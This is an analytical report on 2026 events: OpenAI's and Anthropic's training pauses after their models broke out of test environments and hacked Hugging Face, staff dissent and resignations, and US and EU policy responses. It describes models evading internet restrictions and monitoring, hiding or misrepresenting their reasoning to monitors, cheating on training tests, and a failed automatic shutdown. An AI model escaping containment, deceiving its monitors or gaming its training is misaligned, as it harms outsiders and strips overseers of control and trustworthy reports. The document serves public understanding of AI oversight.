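OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release them. A model reaches that level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

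On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The Framework requires adequate safeguards at the Critical level, so development has to stop only if they are missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes a stricter commitment to pause development at that level.

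OpenAI did more than the Framework required. It acted on Astra before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold, and its two-week pause also covered other new models. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing, although it had rated Sol only High for hacking. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

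The dates suggest that the break-in, not the Framework, caused the two-week pause. The pause began in late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused training after the incident to strengthen its defenses. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." That may be true of the safeguards, some of which OpenAI needed for Astra anyway, but it does not explain why training stopped when it did.

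Without the break-in, OpenAI would probably still have paused some work on Astra in August. It is harder to say how much work it would have paused, because the security controls that Astra's training failed to meet were partly a response to the break-in. Reinforcement learning on the other models would probably have continued.

The Framework was also poorly suited to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI never intended to release. If the model had been rated High, as Sol was, the Framework would mainly have required safeguards before release.

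Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause in February, so its summer pause was a matter of judgment. It had slowed some work earlier in the year, before any of the incidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than the company could check them, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. Labs can evidently slow down without a public shock or a formal trigger. But cheating in training also makes a model less useful to customers, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix it.

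### The restart and the second pause

OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, two days after publishing a report that described the run as still on hold. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said the safeguards were now strong enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

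OpenAI supported the decision with its own tests. In one, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions, so this result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehavior. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

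On September 20 a different, unreleased model got around its internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later and said it had paused training until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its August improvements.

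According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the new monitoring sent an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If that rule applied here, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

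Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its own test environments, and it fixed the additional, previously unknown flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year. One of these vulnerabilities could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

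Should OpenAI have done this more thorough testing before it restarted in August? Suppose the tests would have taken the same 11 days and would have found the gap that the model used in September. If there had been no gap, the 11 days would have been wasted. If there was one, OpenAI would lose 11 days either way, and testing first would also save *X*, the other costs of an escape expressed in days of delay. These include harm to outsiders, lost trust, and the model's abandoned training run, which OpenAI decided to start afresh. Testing first is therefore worthwhile when the probability of a gap is above

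11/(11 + *X*).

The threshold is 50% if *X* is 11 and about 18% if *X* is 50. OpenAI had some reason for confidence because it had tested its defenses during the first pause. But in July its agents had regained internet access within days of an earlier repair. A fairly high estimate was therefore justified even without knowing what happened in September, and the first pause was probably too short.

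### The letter and Amodei's essay

On July 28, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

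The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. They also argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Decoder, the signatories disagreed on much else.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The letter cannot have prompted OpenAI's first steps, because the company had stopped its riskiest research jobs about a week earlier. It may have influenced how OpenAI described those steps, since the company said in August that it was "pacing model development."

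In a September essay, Amodei called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman backed him. Anthropic had made a similar argument in June, before the incidents, when it said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development," according to Semafor.

Amodei's call, and Altman's support for it, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, even if they do it for safety. This may be why Anthropic asked in its August post for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing the industry. A government could remove much of the legal risk by setting the rules itself.

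### Ad hoc and hard to check

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Gizmodo complained that the labs could present themselves as champions of safety without taking much initiative.

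"Ad hoc" fits Anthropic's pause because no published rule determined when it would start or end. The term fits OpenAI's restrictions on Astra less well, because they followed from a policy written years earlier. But OpenAI still chose the tests, judged the results and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It also said in August that it would revise the Framework.

The criticism about verification applies to both companies. OpenAI disclosed its first pause after it had ended, and reported on October 23 that training had resumed three weeks before. Anthropic gave no exact dates. METR and Redwood investigated the behavior of OpenAI's models in the July incident, and METR signed an eight-week agreement with Anthropic that gave it access to transcripts and employees. These were substantial reviews of what the models had done, but neither company announced an outside check that training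 had stopped. Such a check would require access to records of how the company was using its computers.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more favorable. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting a fixed period. That makes sense technically, because an arbitrary delay can end before the repair is finished. But a company that decides for itself when it has met the standard will be tempted to decide early. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, the day after disclosing its pause. The Financial Times reported that the company had skipped British pre-release testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

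### Had the labs foreseen it?

Both companies had written about this kind of behavior before July. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to two failings of its models and said it had described both in earlier safety reports. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model that had been told its surroundings were simulated explained away evidence that they were real. The other was a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST, quotes Anthropic's admission in its report on Mythos Preview that reckless and deceptive behaviors "do not appear to be completely absent."

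OpenAI had already seen a smaller version of the incident internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, described an internal model that got around restrictions on external access to post its work on a public website. OpenAI had suspended the model, added safeguards and restored limited access. The company presented this as evidence that careful internal use catches problems early. It published the article the same day it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models.

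Neither company had given a probability for an escape that would harm outsiders, but both had taken the possibility seriously enough to build monitors. Most of these monitors covered work other than evaluations. OpenAI concentrated on training runs and internal coding agents, which it considered the highest risks, and did not monitor the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got in. Anthropic concluded that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Officials at Aberfan had similarly watched for danger underground while the waste tip grew above the village.

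OpenAI also had a direct warning in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. They repaired the system and let the hacking tests resume. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

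## Optimism and dissent inside the labs, 2020 to 2026

People who build frontier AI have a reputation for optimism. That can mean expecting AI to become far more capable within a few years, or expecting people to be able to manage the dangers, and someone can believe one without the other. Lab employees have long expected faster progress than outsiders have, and they have mostly been closer to right. There is much less evidence about whether they think the dangers are manageable, and a good deal of it comes from employees who resigned because they doubted that they were.

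### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and a large sample of American adults mostly the same questions about AI's future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected that of their own jobs. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

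The staff figures come from a four-day internal poll that drew 1,334 responses from all departments, according to 박정환's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Anthropic did not weight the answers. Employees could skip a question but not answer "don't know." Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the researchers left those respondents out of the percentages. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%.

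Employees who are excited about AI may also be more likely to answer a poll about it. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so suppose it had 5,000 in August. About 1,214 respondents expected a Nobel-level discovery. For the company-wide share to be as low as 39%, only 736 of the 3,666 employees who did not respond, or 20%, could have agreed. It is hard to believe that the two groups differed that much, and they would have had to differ even more if the workforce was smaller in August. If half of those who did not respond agreed, the company-wide share would be about 61%. Response bias may well have inflated the 91%, but it probably doesn't explain the gap.

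Better information may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic's staff can use models the public has never seen. In November an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But knowing what a model can do doesn't make someone a good judge of its effects. OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated ChatGPT's audience, and Amodei's warning about unemployment has so far looked premature.

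### Do they think the dangers are manageable?

The survey covered AI's abilities, adoption and autonomy, the time it saves, and the prospects of workers who lose their jobs. The answers do not show whether employees think their company can keep a very capable model under control.

Surveys from 2024 by the Pew Research Center (2025) come a little closer. Among AI experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. Among the public, the figures were 17% and 35%. But both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax. Someone can expect a technology to do more good than harm without thinking it is under control. The experts were also not specifically employees of frontier labs.

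Specialists have been more worried about extinction than other forecasters. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability about eight times the superforecasters'. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, personally estimated the probability at more than 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

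Many worried employees also seem to rely on the belief that dangerous AI is coming anyway and that their own company will handle it better than its rivals. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 12% if the company drops out and 10% if it continues. The engineer can think the risk is appalling and still go to work without contradiction. But engineers at OpenAI and Google can make the same calculation about their own employers, and the 12% depends partly on how hard all the companies are racing.

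### From Anthropic's founding to the OpenAI board crisis

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees said the group did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they did not take safety seriously enough (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early hires were already worried about AI.

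OpenAI thus lost some of its most safety-minded researchers and gained a competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started one.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

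The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

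The employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. But many admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation. Whatever their reasons, nearly all of them opposed his removal, and the board could not enforce it even though it had the legal power to remove the chief executive.

### Leike's resignation and the "Right to Warn"

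In July 2023 OpenAI created a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

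That month Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, had refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on losing shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

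In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangers of AI were not illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

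California's SB 53 later put part of this into law. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law doesn't clearly protect discussions with a private evaluator such as METR.

### The departures of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*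 (Stanciuc, 2026).

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint deserves particular attention because someone who writes safety reports sees both the evidence and what the company decides to publish.

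On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their differing accounts of the reason. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni thought the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

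In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about whether people could still monitor Astra's reasoning, which The Information had reported in September. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

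OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The differing explanations could mean that three people broke different rules or that the company looked for grounds to remove them, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees publicly, but it could have asked an independent lawyer to examine the evidence and publish a finding.

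Even if OpenAI was right about the three employees it dismissed, others who don't know which conversation with an auditor was forbidden will probably talk to auditors less. OpenAI had good reason to want more of these conversations, because it had already missed one internal warning that May.

### Should worried employees leave?

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." The case for leaving is that skilled employees speed up dangerous work and lend their employers credibility, and that a lab can ignore a worried researcher who keeps doing the job. People outside the labs can also speak more freely.

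But if employees who doubt a lab's safety leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, their share of the staff falls even when no one changes their mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 seriously doubt its safety, and each year 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave. After two years, 147 doubters and 567 others remain, and the doubters' share has fallen from 30% to 21%. Managers may then think that concern about safety is declining.

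Whether someone should stay at a lab depends on their job. Someone who can stop a training run or insist on an outside review may do more good inside. The case for staying is weaker for someone who only makes models more capable, as Coxon did in pre-training. Bengio's advice is less convincing for people in Korbak's former position, because outside evaluators need someone inside who understands the systems and will answer their questions.

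### The doubts about release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

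They gave two main technical reasons. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. The second concerns models' written reasoning, which researchers have relied on to catch bad intentions. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

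"Many" is imprecise, and two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the staff at two companies when Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. Some of the sources also worked elsewhere, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. The July letter on pacing is better evidence of how widespread the concern is, because hundreds of people at Anthropic signed it, but it did not call any particular model unsafe. Together, the sources' accounts and the letter make it likely that serious doubt extends well beyond a few dissidents, though they don't show that most employees share it.

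An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is a good objection to the proposal for internal use only. For example, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. A lab could also use a dangerous model to speed up its own research while outsiders knew less about it.

### Why people who see the danger continue

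Selective hiring can explain the faith in rapid progress, since few people who think AI is overrated apply to a frontier lab. At Anthropic, it should also have favored people who worry about AI's risks. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) describes an interview in which the company asked an applicant how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question is probably less revealing now that applicants discuss it online and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

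Rapid growth has also weakened whatever the early hiring achieved. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That figure could come from hiring alone, since a company that doubled its staff in nine months would have the same median even if nobody had left. But it means about half the staff joined after the company had become extremely valuable, and Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are coming for the right reasons. He tries to pass on the founders' beliefs through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly called "Dario Vision Quests," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post.

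Shares give employees a reason to hope that the danger is small. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading on November 19, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. In November, people at both companies were telling Mills that their models were too dangerous to release, although employees should have been most confident then if money determined what they believed. They spoke anonymously, as OpenAI's current employees had in the 2024 letter. Money seems to affect what people will say under their own names, and whether they resign, more than what they believe. Fear of retaliation could produce the same pattern, and the two can overlap, as they did for Kokotajlo, who could have lost his shares for criticizing OpenAI.

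Secrecy and poor communication between teams explain some mistakes, such as the warning OpenAI missed in May 2026, but not why companies continue after their staff, their chief executives and the public have all heard about the danger.

People can also become less concerned about a problem they see often, as NASA managers did with damaged O-rings. Anthropic's July incidents fit that pattern, because its earlier safety reports had described both of the failings behind them. The researchers in the November account fit it less well, because recent advances had shocked them, but their executives may fit it better, since several employees told Mills that management was out of touch with the severity of the risks.

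Rivalry explains the most cases, including why Anthropic released Claude after first holding it back, and why people who left OpenAI over safety went on to build competing models. It also explains how Amodei and Altman can call for slower development while their companies keep training models. Each could believe the danger is serious and still think that stopping alone would let a competitor take the lead. Rivalry is also a convenient excuse, because a company can nearly always name a competitor it considers less careful. It does not explain failures such as leaving evaluations unmonitored, which a lab could have fixed easily without losing its lead.

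### The labs' reply

The labs can answer that few industries publish so much evidence against themselves. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins by its models and reported those it found, and it warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Hubinger kept his job after publicly agreeing with a departing critic, which would be unusual at an oil company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants AI companies to compete on safety.

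Outside critics differ in their assessments of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed." Both judgments could be true, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and also closer to building something it can't control.

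Outsiders could not have written much of this history if the labs had not published their failures, but the labs choose what to disclose and when. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress toward goals that include solving the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of that progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, although the report ends with comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

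Employing critics is weaker evidence than publishing failures, because a company can tolerate dissent without acting on it. American intelligence agencies employed people who warned about al Qaeda for years. A better sign is whether a lab gives something up because of what its critics say. Anthropic limited access to Mythos and told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Even choices like these are hard to call sacrifices. Mills pointed out in August that Anthropic's app reached first place in American app store rankings after the company refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government contracts.

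Anthropic could easily settle part of the argument by polling its staff. In four days, it collected 1,334 answers from them about what they expected of AI. It could ask them in the same way, anonymously, whether its strongest unreleased model is safe to release and whether they would feel free to say if it weren't. An outside body could run the poll and publish the results.

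## What governments did after the incidents of summer 2026

By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the United States still had no new federal law on frontier AI. It had a voluntary accord with six companies, several bills, and a small testing center that had been renamed. The European Union had binding rules, but it had agreed on them in 2023, mainly for models on the market.

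| Kind | Response | Does it answer the incidents? | Whom it binds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Five Eyes statement, June | It came before them | Nobody | At once |
| Voluntary agreement | White House Accord, September 29 | Yes, in a clause on unintended hacking | Six companies, "morally" | December 31 and January 31 |
| Voluntary agreement | US and Chinese talks, September and November | Partly, through a channel for incidents | Nobody | No date |
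| Binding rules | EU duties on general-purpose models | They came before them and hardly reach unreleased models | Developers who sell in Europe | Enforceable since August 2 |
| Proposed rules | SAFE AI Act | Yes, including models used only inside a lab | Nobody until it passes | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| Proposed rules | MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Partly | Nobody until they pass | Only after passage |
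| Capacity | American and British testing bodies | Partly | Companies that choose to cooperate | Already at work |

### Warnings before and after

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning in June, before any lab had disclosed a break-in. Regan (2026) reported on June 23, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, that the agencies expected AI models to be able to overwhelm government and business defenses within months rather than years. Four weeks later, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models.

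The warning gave a time frame that others could plan around and later check, which the FAA did not do in 1999 when it used the word "unlikely." But a lab's own test was a less obvious source of an attack than a criminal gang or a hostile state.

In November the Government Accountability Office reported on a different danger, the misuse of chatbots. Its investigators posed as attackers, asked four leading chatbots for help with a bombing and an attack on the power grid, and had usable plans for each in under 12 hours. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) cites this as evidence that the companies cannot regulate themselves. The investigation shows that safeguards against misuse are weak, but stronger ones would not stop a model from breaking out of a test.

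### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29 President Trump signed a short accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed in December as SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. First, the companies would monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team would check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor would check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

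The clause on hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents, since Meta had also disclosed one by then. An auditor who asked OpenAI which activities it did not monitor might also have found the gap that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team is less certain to help, because OpenAI already had staff who noticed problems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. Executives would find it harder to ignore reports that go directly to the board.

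Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei signed but called it only "a start." David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they would also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor hired in December may have no agreed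 minimum standard to check against for a month, and the companies will write that standard themselves.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, thinks the accord is stronger than it seems. He and other officials told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. Presumably they mean that a company could face lawsuits if its board received a damning audit and told investors that all was well. But securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company can often protect itself by disclosing the danger. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify," and investors bought the shares anyway. Securities law also does little for outsiders such as Hugging Face, who may own no shares in the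 lab whose model attacks them.

### Three bills, and the one law already in force

On July 23, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in response. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the government order a risky model shut down or restricted (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

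The same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. It provided for audits, incident reports and uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had probably been preparing these bills before the news broke, since two days is too short to write them from scratch.

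The process then slowed. By September 17, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argued that, because of the summer's incidents, the government should set mandatory standards and independent audits should be compulsory.

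*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

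The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, even internal. The government could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Jacobs justified the bill by pointing out that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

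Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing.

A release license would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The SAFE AI Act's rule on internal use comes closer to covering it, but the model did its damage during a test, so labs' internal evaluators would also need rules for their tests. Kornbluh suggests sealed environments like those laboratories use for deadly pathogens.

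The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is the delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would start only after 18 months. METR's time horizons for software tasks have been doubling every 3.6 months or so. If that continued for 18 months, there would be five doublings, and the longest horizon would grow from 27 hours to

27 × 2⁵ = 864 hours,

or about five months of full-time work. The trend may not last, but officials would probably be applying the first rules to very different models from the ones Congress had in mind.

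Other proposals deal with delay more directly. Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Kornbluh proposes default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying certain untreated wastes after set dates unless regulators had written standards by then. Such a default sets the consequence of a regulator's delay in advance, and it gives companies a reason to want the standards finished.

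None of the three bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will control the next one, but Trump can veto what it passes.

Europe's rules are already law, and they require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. But officials found with Mythos Preview that they have little authority over models that are not on the European market, which include a research model that escapes from an American lab's test.

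### The testing bodies

The American testing center opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly what Congress first gave it, and compares this with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Britain's institute, which started with £100 million, is a fairer comparison because the FDA has far more products to review, but the American center still looks badly underfunded next to it.

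Its workload has grown. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). By October it had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. The reviews are voluntary and secret. Kornbluh thinks they are clearly not rigorous enough, but the secrecy makes that hard to check. Officials have good reason to keep attack methods secret, but less reason to hide whether a model passed.

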